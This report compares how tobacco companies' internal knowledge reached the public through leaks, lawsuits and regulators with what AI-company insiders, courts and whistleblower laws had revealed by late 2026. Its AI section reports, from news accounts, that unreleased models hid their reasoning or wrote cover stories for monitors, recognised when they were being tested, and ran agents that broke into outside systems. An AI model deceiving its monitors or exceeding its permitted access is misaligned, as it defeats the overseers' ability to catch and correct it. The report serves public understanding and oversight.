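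Outsiders know much less about Japan Tobacco, which was not part of the Master Settlement Agreement and so had no duty under it to publish its files. Researchers searched UCSF's archive for the 2010 study *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* and found 1,181 documents, only 39 of them relevant. They added 12 items from the websites of Japan Tobacco and the Chinese industry. The study reports, citing an earlier work, that even Japanese courts cannot subpoena the company's internal records. It also counts only 24 legal cases involving Japan Tobacco by May 2008, compared with 3,329 against BAT by the end of 2007.

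In 1999 Japan Tobacco bought Reynolds's business outside the United States, including an arrangement for a factory in northeastern China to make Camel cigarettes. Reynolds had to publish its litigation documents, but Japan Tobacco did not. Researchers might therefore find Reynolds's plans for Camel in China from before the sale, but they have little chance of finding Japan Tobacco's later plans.

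Japan's delegation to the first two rounds of negotiations on the tobacco treaty had nobody from the finance ministry, which oversees Japan Tobacco. By the sixth round, the finance ministry had as many representatives as the health ministry. The study describes this as a possible sign of the industry's influence. Japan Tobacco's letters might show whether the company had asked for the change, but researchers have not obtained a substantial set of its files through a lawsuit or a leak.

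### Whether companies began to write less down

If companies learned from exposure to keep sensitive matters out of writing, their later files would look cleaner even if they behaved just as badly. There is good evidence that companies tried to limit what employees wrote. Judge Kessler found that BAT companies "constantly exhorted" their employees to avoid putting anything in writing. Wells's "deadwood" memo of 1985 and Philip Morris's dealings with its Cologne laboratory are other examples.

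But every example that can be dated comes from before the leaks and court orders of the 1990s. David Hardy's 1970 warning shows that the companies were already worried plaintiffs would obtain their papers. The habit therefore began before the public exposure, though exposure may have strengthened it.

The evidence about how much employees wrote is weaker for later years. Companies still had policies in 2014 that limited what employees wrote. They also withheld a large share of recent documents, but that reflects how much they kept secret and doesn't show whether employees wrote less. Philip Morris deleted emails, so a thin file may not mean that its employees wrote little.

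The leaks from Philip Morris International suggest employees were still writing down sensitive things in the 2010s. Email probably made this hard to prevent, since people use it for conversations they might once have had in person. Nobody has measured whether tobacco companies now write less than they did in the 1970s, and this would be very difficult to measure from files the companies themselves chose to keep.

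## Which route revealed more, and which depended on which

Insiders were the first to reveal about half of the central facts about the tobacco industry, but courts later produced more and better evidence on almost all of them. The table gives the date when outsiders could first see good evidence of each fact, meaning a company's own papers, a sworn account from someone involved, or an admission by the company.

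| Fact | First good public evidence | Route | Main later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company scientists privately accepted that smoking causes cancer | 1994: leaked Brown & Williamson and BAT papers | Insider | By 1998: report on the 1958 visit to several companies (discovery) |
| Executives knew that nicotine is addictive | May 1994: the Yeaman memo | Insider | By 1998: papers from Philip Morris and the Tobacco Institute (discovery) |
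| Companies controlled nicotine levels | June 1994: high-nicotine Y-1 tobacco | FDA inquiry, after an insider's tip | By 1998: Reynolds's study of Marlboro (discovery) |
| Companies studied and wanted smokers under 18 | January 1998: Reynolds papers from the *Mangini* suit, though one memo had surfaced in 1995 | Discovery | 1998: Philip Morris papers at the Minnesota trial (discovery) |
| Lawyers steered scientific research | 1988: the *Cipollone* trial | Discovery | 1994: leaked papers (insider); 1998: papers withheld as privileged (discovery) |
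| Companies planned to remove or destroy damaging papers | 1994: the "deadwood" memo | Insider | 2002: proof of destruction in Rolah McCabe's suit (discovery) |

Insiders were the first to reveal three of the six facts, and discovery was the first to reveal two. The FDA established the sixth, the companies' control of nicotine, through its own research and with help from Jeffrey Wigand. This count depends on how strong the evidence has to be. The *Cipollone* trial had already produced evidence in 1988 that companies suppressed unwelcome research, and a reader who accepts weaker evidence could also credit discovery with revealing the fact about cancer.

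Discovery showed much more about how widely people in the industry shared these views. The Yeaman memo recorded what one company's general counsel thought about addiction in 1963. Walburn quotes a 1969 document in which William Dunn of Philip Morris asked whether the company really wanted to "tout cigarette smoke as a drug". He added, "It is, of course", but warned of "dangerous FDA implications" if the idea spread outside the company. In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations arm, passed on a warning attributed to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon that addiction was the "most potent weapon" an opposing lawyer could have, since the companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

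The same is true of the lawyers' control of research. Minnesota's lawyers found handwritten notes in Lorillard's files, apparently from a 1978 industry meeting. The writer complained that the industry had again "abdicated" the direction of its research to lawyers, with almost no involvement from scientists or managers. The 1980 warning is secondhand, and nobody has identified the meeting for certain. But such papers from three other organizations make it hard to dismiss the leaked ones as the opinions of a few people at Brown & Williamson.

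The main advantage of the leaks was that outsiders could read the industry's documents on cancer and addiction roughly four years before the Minnesota files opened. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, date the turning point in tobacco control to 1995, when the first research on the industry's documents appeared. They also credit the revelations with helping to start negotiations for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 1996. That research used Merrell Williams's papers, which supports the view that the leak mattered most. However, some of their evidence came later. For example, the finding that the industry used youth smoking prevention programs to fight regulation comes from a 2002 study, published after the courts had opened far more files.

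### The Joe Camel documents

In December 1991 Janet Mangini, a family lawyer in San Francisco, sued Reynolds to end its Camel cigarette advertising campaign, which featured a cartoon camel called Joe. Earlier that year *JAMA* had published an accusation that the campaign targeted children. No leak had prompted the suit. Two of Mangini's lawyers, Coughlin and Janecek, describe what followed in *A Review of R.J. Reynolds' Internal Documents Produced in Mangini* (1998).

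The trial court dismissed the case because it thought the federal law on cigarette labels and advertising overrode Mangini's claim. An appeals court disagreed, and in 1994 the California Supreme Court unanimously let her proceed. Reynolds and its advertising agencies then produced several million pages. Reynolds settled in September 1997, three months before the trial date. It had agreed to end the campaign, and paid $10 million to the California cities and counties that had joined the suit. The settlement also required the public release of the company's confidential papers on Joe Camel and youth marketing.

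Congressman Henry Waxman released 81 of the documents on January 14, 1998, according to Time's *Smoke Gets in Your Aye*. His office's record, *Tobacco Companies’ Efforts to Target Children* (1998), shows that he and two colleagues also released a set about Philip Morris that day.

The Reynolds papers included the 1974 presentation to the board about smokers aged 14 to 24. The public first saw it because of *Mangini*, though it appears to be the same document that Richard Hurt later cited from Minnesota's files. In its ten-year forecast of April 1976, Reynolds concluded that it "must soon establish a successful new brand" among 14- to 18-year-olds. In the March 1977 version, it made a similar case about people aged 18 to 25. Mangini's lawyers think the company had only cleaned up its language. They may be right, because Reynolds went on collecting figures on smokers aged 14 to 17. In July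 1980 an executive complained to the chairman that Philip Morris had 59 percent of that age group and Reynolds only 19.9 percent.

These papers also contradicted testimony to Congress. James Johnston, then head of Reynolds, had said in April 1994 that "we do not survey anyone under the age of 18". The Los Angeles Times' *R.J. Reynolds Targeted Kids, Records Show* describes a company survey of more than 11,000 teenagers aged 14 to 17. Johnston used the present tense, so the older surveys do not prove that he lied, but his statement gave listeners little reason to suspect that they existed.

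Reynolds replied that its critics had "cherrypicked" a few papers from about 100,000 documents and ignored the standards of the time. It also said that a 1987 memo about smokers aged 13 to 24 contained a typing error and should have read 18 to 24. A typing error could explain one memo, but not years of surveys of 14- to 17-year-olds. The papers are less conclusive about Joe Camel. They show that Reynolds had badly wanted teenage customers in the 1970s and early 1980s, and a 1988 memo recommended placing advertisements near video arcades and fast-food restaurants. Mangini's lawyers infer from this history that Reynolds designed the later campaign for children. The inference is reasonable, but many of the young people who gathered at the places recommended in the 1988 memo were adults.

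The case also shows that a large set of files can help outsiders check a company's explanation of a single document. In a 1973 memo that surfaced in 1995, Claude Teague wrote that Reynolds "must get our share of the youth market". The company answered that his ideas were not its policy and that he did not deal with its marketing staff. Outsiders had no good way to check this. The papers released in 1998 included a June 1974 document showing that Teague had met marketing staff and outside advertisers to discuss cigarettes for the "beginning smoker".

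### Whether the leaks set off the state suits

Mississippi sued in the same month that newspapers first reported on Williams's papers, and Minnesota followed three months later. In 1999 Minnesota's lawyer Michael Ciresi and colleagues wrote that new revelations in 1994 had "ignited" the new wave of litigation, and they listed Waxman's hearings, the FDA's disclosures and the leaked papers. But Ciresi also says that he and Roberta Walburn planned Minnesota's suit years earlier, so the leak may not have prompted it.

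| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 or 1990 | Ciresi and Walburn decide to pursue the industry, by Ciresi's account |
| December 1991 | Mangini sues Reynolds |
| February 1994 | The FDA opens its inquiry |
| About March 1994 | State attorneys general file a brief supporting Mangini |
| April 14, 1994 | The heads of the tobacco companies testify to Congress |
| May 7, 1994 | The *New York Times* publishes the first story on Williams's papers |
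| May 1994 | Mississippi sues |
| August 1994 | Minnesota sues |

In a 2024 interview with the Minnesota Historical Society, Ciresi gave two dates for the decision. He first placed it in about 1992, after Walburn came back from a year working for Senator Paul Wellstone. He then said it was 1989 or 1990, before she left. Both dates are well before the leak, so the discrepancy doesn't affect his main point.

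Even if the suit was planned early, the revelations could still have set off the wave. Ciresi's firm could not sue without clients, and he says it approached the state "as we got toward 1994". Hubert Humphrey and the head of Blue Cross then had to decide whether to sue an industry that had never paid a smoker. Ciresi recalls that the attorney general's office was enthusiastic and had already thought about suing. He does not say whether the leak affected either client. It could have made the suit look easier to win, even if both had agreed to it before May.

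The brief in *Mangini* is better evidence than later recollections, because the states filed it at the time. Coughlin and Janecek date it two months before the first state suit over medical costs, which puts it in about March 1994. They count 23 attorneys general but list 27 states, including Minnesota and Mississippi. Both states were therefore willing to oppose a tobacco company in court before the press had reported on Williams's papers. But supporting someone else's suit over advertising takes much less commitment than bringing one for billions of dollars. The FDA's inquiry had also begun by then, and Victor DeNoble was talking to its staff, so the brief does not show what the states would have done without any insiders.

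The leak was more closely connected to Mississippi's suit, because Williams gave his papers to Richard Scruggs, one of the lawyers behind it. But Scruggs was already preparing a claim when he got them, so they probably did not give him the idea, though they may have affected when Mississippi sued or how confident it was.

Mississippi and Minnesota then took very different paths. Ciresi says Mississippi "didn't really want to do the discovery" and that its attorney general, Mike Moore, wanted a quick settlement. Ciresi is describing a rival, but Mississippi did settle before trial. So even the state with the earliest access to Williams's papers ended up using the documents Minnesota had selected.

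Most other states were slow to sue after the leak. Ciresi remembers only seven or eight suits from 1994 to 1996, with many more states joining once Moore had a national settlement in sight. His count may be low, but if the pattern is right, more states sued because of the prospect of money than because of the documents.

The chronology therefore rules out the simplest version of the claim, that Williams's leak gave Minnesota's lawyers the idea of suing. It cannot show whether Minnesota would have found two willing clients, or a receptive judge, without the leak. The leak also depended on litigation, since Williams got the papers through his work on Brown & Williamson's defense.

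### Who detects corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposed alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed cases that judges had dismissed, most settlements below $3 million and some other cases, which left 216. For each case, they searched about 800 news reports to find the person or organization that had started the exposure.

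The sample contained 152 fraud cases, excluding those that the companies' own boards and managers had brought to light. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 percent, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, and law firms only 3 percent.

These figures favor insiders, but they measure who raised the alarm first, not how much each group revealed. The study credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the fraud at the energy company Enron, although many people think of Sherron Watkins, an employee, as the whistleblower. By the same rule, Minnesota's lawyers would get no credit for anything they found about addiction, because the Yeaman memo was already public.

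Shareholders' lawyers were also unlikely to be the first to find fraud. A 1995 law allowed them discovery only if they already had evidence, so they usually needed somebody else to find the fraud. Dyck and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits can punish fraud and make other people's accusations more credible, but work only alongside other ways of detecting it. Their conclusion fits the tobacco suits fairly well, though in Mangini's case the early warning came from published research rather than an insider.

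Money made a large difference to whether employees came forward. Under a federal law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. Such rewards are most common in health care, where employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The law would have offered little to most tobacco insiders, because their companies were accused of deceiving smokers, not overbilling the government. But tobacco insiders faced similar risks to the employees who exposed these frauds. In 82 percent of the fraud cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their job significantly changed.

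The study could include only frauds that somebody had discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) later estimated how many go unnoticed. It used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which led others to examine the firm's former clients unusually closely. It concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, which would mean that insiders and lawsuits together miss most of them.

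### Discovery as a form of regulation

A lawsuit can also serve as a form of regulation. In *Discovery as Regulation*, Zambrano (2020) notes that Congress often relies on private plaintiffs to enforce important laws, such as those on competition and employment. He argues that these plaintiffs need discovery to investigate companies, just as government agencies need the power to demand files. He also argues that companies may behave better if they know an opponent's lawyers could someday read their records.

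One of his examples is a former lifeguard's sexual harassment suit against the city of Boca Raton, Florida, which was probably worth only tens of thousands of dollars. Discovery showed that the city had not properly told employees about its harassment policy or kept track of supervisors' conduct. After the Supreme Court ruled for the lifeguard, employers around the country rewrote their own policies. In his view, the cost of discovery should be weighed against these wider benefits and against the cost of a comparable agency investigation.

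Minnesota's suit fits this theory well, because a state court could order Philip Morris to produce the kind of papers the company had largely refused to give Waxman. Minnesota also sued mainly under consumer and antitrust laws, which are closer to the laws Zambrano has in mind than the injury claims in *Cipollone* were.

Zambrano recognizes that protective orders can keep discovery material from the public. The public usually learns from discovery only if someone in the case wants the papers released.

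Stancil (2018), in *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation*, had already criticized earlier arguments of this kind. He accepts that discovery can expose wrongdoing but thinks nobody can measure its benefits well enough to say how much discovery society should want. More discovery also costs more money, which could be spent on something else. He also objects that plaintiffs pursue their own interests, which will match the public's only by accident.

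The state tobacco suits support that last objection. Most attorneys general were ready to accept the 1997 settlement, which had weak disclosure terms, and the public got the Minnesota archive largely because Humphrey refused. Relying on clients like him for disclosure would be a risky way to design a legal system. A settlement can reduce this problem by requiring publication, as the *Mangini* settlement did, but the plaintiff still has to ask for it.

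Stancil's point about measurement is less troubling for tobacco, where discovery exposed decades of deception about a product that kills many of its users. But tobacco is an extreme case, so it cannot show that equally broad discovery would be worthwhile against a typical company. Zambrano concedes that it may be impossible to measure whether the system as a whole strikes the right balance. He and Stancil disagree mainly about what courts should do without that measurement.

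### Social media as a second test

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. A 2019 slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems, and that teenagers with other difficulties more often said Instagram helped.

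As with tobacco, some officials were already concerned before the leak. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general urged Facebook to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children. A group of states announced a joint investigation that November, two months after the first stories, and 33 states sued the company, by then called Meta, in October 2023. Haugen's disclosures probably encouraged the states.

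The lawsuits gave more detail about what Meta knew. The states alleged in their complaint that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 since early 2019 and had closed only a fraction of the accounts. In a filing that became public in November 2025, school districts and other plaintiffs described a 2020 Meta experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs accused Meta of burying the result, while Meta said it had ended the work because the method was flawed.

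Readers could not easily settle that dispute, because the plaintiffs had chosen the passages and many of the underlying files remained confidential. Haugen had also selected her documents, but they reached the public sooner. The 2019 slide she leaked came out after about two years, and the 2020 experiment the plaintiffs cited came out after about five.

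## What employees have revealed about AI companies

Employees of AI companies have mostly given the public warnings rather than documents. Nobody has leaked internal documents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or its rival Anthropic on the scale that Merrell Williams leaked them from Brown & Williamson. The one major disclosure based on leaked papers concerned employment contracts, not research.

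| Disclosure | Date | What it brought |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | May 2024 | Documents |
| "Right to Warn" letter | June 2024 | A judgment of risk, and first-hand facts about confidentiality agreements |
| Suchir Balaji on training data | October 2024 | First-hand facts and a legal opinion |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | September 2026 | A judgment of risk |
| David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI | October 2026 | A judgment of the company's culture |
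| Axios report on unreleased models | November 2026 | Anonymous accounts of internal tests, and judgments of risk |

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

When Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, quit in April 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to criticize it. He refused, even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

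In May the news site Vox reported the terms and then published some of the company's papers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known that the exit papers included a threat to take back departing employees' vested shares, but his signature was on corporate documents that gave the company the power to do so. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

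The leaked OpenAI papers let outsiders compare an executive's account with the company's own documents, as the Brown & Williamson papers had done on a much larger scale. They did not show how dangerous OpenAI's models were, but they helped explain why so few former employees had discussed the subject. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team working on control of very advanced AI, was one of the few who did. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).

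In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". The signers objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from speaking. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, and not to punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The letter contained no test results or internal papers. Later proposals for whistleblower laws addressed its complaints.

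That October, Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped gather its training data, said publicly that the company had broken copyright law. Meyer (2024) covered the claim in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Balaji knew first-hand what data the company had collected, but the courts must decide whether collecting it was illegal. Weeks later, lawyers for the *New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI, named him as someone likely to have relevant documents. He could have told them what to ask for, much as Jeffrey Wigand did for the FDA. He died that November, and the medical examiner ruled his death a suicide.

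### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views by September 13.

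Coxon revealed little about what Anthropic had done. He told Mills, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He also said it was "just a daily fact" of the work that models know when they are being tested, but Anthropic had already published similar findings.

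The public learned more from the replies to Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls Hubinger's statement unprompted, although he was answering Coxon. The extinction figure is a personal estimate. The remark about the missing plan is more informative because Hubinger leads the work it describes.

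Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." No tobacco executive responded to a former employee this way. In 1998 the head of Philip Morris still told a jury that he did not know whether smoking caused disease. The Brown & Williamson papers did so much damage because they showed that a company privately believed what it publicly denied. Anthropic does not deny the general danger, so to do similar damage a leaker would have to reveal something more specific, such as a test result the company had withheld or a warning its managers had overruled.

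In the three weeks after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused training of its most capable models, and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on September 29. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists these events and also reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

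Amodei's essay is the easiest of these to connect to Coxon, because Amodei was openly responding to him. The rest is harder to attribute because, in the same month, AI companies disclosed new incidents in which their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside systems, including government websites. Those disclosures could have prompted a pause even if no one had resigned.

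### David Robinson and three fired researchers

David Robinson was better placed than Coxon to know what his company had kept from the public. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, so he probably knew some of what they left out. He resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

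Robinson argued that OpenAI had grown by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate as cautiously as nuclear plants. His main example was a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in had been public knowledge since July.

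An OpenAI employee who quit and called for nuclear-level safeguards did not accuse his colleagues of hiding what they knew. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. The company had paused training before his essay appeared, and no later change in its policy clearly traces to him.

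Two days before the essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied this in an open letter on October 8. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), they said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety.

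The public cannot tell who is right because neither side has said what the information was. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling details of its security, for example, but a much weaker one in hiding a failed safety test. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the letter also warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak in ways that used to be a normal part of the job. If so, the dismissals could reduce later disclosures regardless of what the three researchers did.

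### The Axios report on unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios published the broadest insider account so far, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use.

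The report's sources also said that internal tests had shown the models to be difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for whoever was monitoring them. This would weaken one of the main ways of catching a model that breaks its rules.

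Outsiders can confirm part of what Mills reports. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so Anthropic had a stronger model than it was selling. The claims about control are harder to check, since Mills gives no test results and doesn't say how often the models hid their reasoning. "Many employees" is also vague for two companies that employ thousands, and some of the sources worked at neither.

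Neither company disputed the account in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Both described steps they had already taken, and by early December neither had announced a change in response to the report.

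### Compared with the Brown & Williamson papers

No AI disclosure up to December 2026 resembles Williams's 4,000 pages. The exit agreements were genuine company documents, but there were few of them and they covered one employment practice. The Axios report is closer in subject because it describes what companies know about their products' dangers, but readers have to trust the sources and the reporter. The tobacco documents required less trust, since Brown & Williamson's general counsel, for example, could not plausibly disown a memo he had written.

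Copying files has probably become riskier. Williams was poorly paid and only had to get paper past a guard, while an AI researcher may own shares worth millions and works on computers that can record which files someone opens or copies. But an AI company's employees can warn the public without taking any files, and many journalists will listen to them.

The lack of a large leak is weak evidence that AI companies have nothing damaging in their files. The Yeaman memo was 31 years old when it became public, while OpenAI was founded only in 2015.

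### Legal protection in December 2026

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of companies that train the largest AI models. The European Union has had an online reporting channel since November 2025, and its general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. In Congress, the best-known proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025.

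| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over the matter | No official count; the attorney general's annual reports begin in 2027 |
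| EU channel | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former employees | Breaches of the AI Act | The European AI Office, anonymously if they wish | No known public disclosure has come from it |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to address serious dangers | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer | None, since it is only a bill |

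SB 53 would have given little protection to the people who spoke out in 2026. Coxon trained models, so he probably did not count as an employee responsible for managing risk. The law also does not protect posts on X or essays in magazines. The three researchers OpenAI fired may well have qualified, but the law does not protect disclosures to an outside safety organization. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

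Whether SB 53 protects an employee also depends on the subject of the report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. Her concerns would probably not have met that definition. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use her case to show how hard it is to prove that a firing was retaliation. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for reports that qualify. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

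European rules are broader in that they can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent. But EU countries enforce this protection through their national laws, so an employee in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office and still have trouble using European law against an American employer.

Federal protection could also mean losing California's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protection for employees survived.

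In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, that the company's agreements could discourage employees from reporting to regulators. The commission can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in large cases. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so its employees now have a stronger reason to report to the commission if they think the company has misled investors about safety. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed far more fraud in health care, where rewards of this kind are common. But the commission deals with deceived investors, and an AI company can create a danger without deceiving its investors about it.

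### The case for relying on insiders, and its limits

The best argument for relying on insiders is that they can see a danger before anyone is hurt. A lawsuit normally requires an injured plaintiff, and smokers began suing only after many people had become ill. An AI company's employees may see a model deceive its testers months before release. Sayidali and colleagues make this argument when they call for stronger protection for insiders, and it is stronger for AI than for tobacco if a single AI failure could be catastrophic.

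However, an insider often sees only part of the company. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, which suggests that few people there remember how the company made its earlier decisions. Similarly, Victor DeNoble did not know who had decided to close his laboratory at Philip Morris.

Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that some skeptics also think warnings of doom help AI companies by making their products seem all-powerful. Coxon answered that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested. This makes a financial motive unlikely, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Even if he is sincere, his forecast could be wrong.

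On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people followed his advice, the companies would lose the employees most likely to notice a danger and object to it. These are also the people SB 53 was written to protect. Those who remained might be more comfortable with the risks and less inclined to report them.

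Leaving can also free people to talk. Coxon and Robinson both went public as they resigned, and all five of the tobacco informants David Kessler described were former employees. DeNoble and William Farone had left Philip Morris in 1984, but their knowledge was useful ten years later because the company was still disputing the same facts about nicotine. Knowledge of AI systems goes out of date much faster. A researcher who left in October could not have described a model the company first tested in November. Bengio's advice could therefore lead to more public warnings for a while, and then leave outsiders knowing less about the newest models.

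The tobacco informants were most useful when someone could check what they said, as the FDA did with Wigand's tip about high-nicotine tobacco. To check the claim that unreleased models write cover stories, an outsider would need the models or the records of their tests, and the companies control both.

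## What courts, regulators and outside reviewers have obtained from AI companies

Courts and government investigators can demand AI companies' private test records, but by early December 2026 they had made few of them public. Lawsuits have produced thousands of pages about how executives treated each other and where training data came from. The more useful evidence on safety came from a state investigation and from an outside reviewer that Anthropic had given access.

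### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and put $38 million into it in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. Musk owned a rival AI company, so he stood to gain from damaging OpenAI. He could also afford years of litigation, unlike the smokers who sued in the 1980s.

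Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. Techyes (2026) notes that they included parts of the depositions (sworn pretrial interviews) of most of the main people involved. Jurors then heard evidence for about three weeks in April and May 2026.

The testimony most relevant to safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made what appears to be the same accusation about the model GPT-4 Turbo. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert on nonprofits, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, told jurors that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned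 out to be safe.

The *Wall Street Journal* had published a version of this story in March 2025, and the trial added a first-hand account under oath. Murati's testimony is evidence that OpenAI's chief executive misled a colleague about a safety check, but it does not show that the model was dangerous or what the board would have found.

Most of the other testimony about Altman concerned his honesty in general. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and leading scientist, wrote a memo for board members in 2023, collecting screenshots at their request. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirms its opening claim that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Tasha McCauley, who voted to fire Altman that year, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Shivon Zilis, another former board member, said the board was extremely concerned that the company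 had released ChatGPT without telling it.

Altman told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Some of his critics had wanted him to stay. Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he feared OpenAI would be destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Murati had also wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

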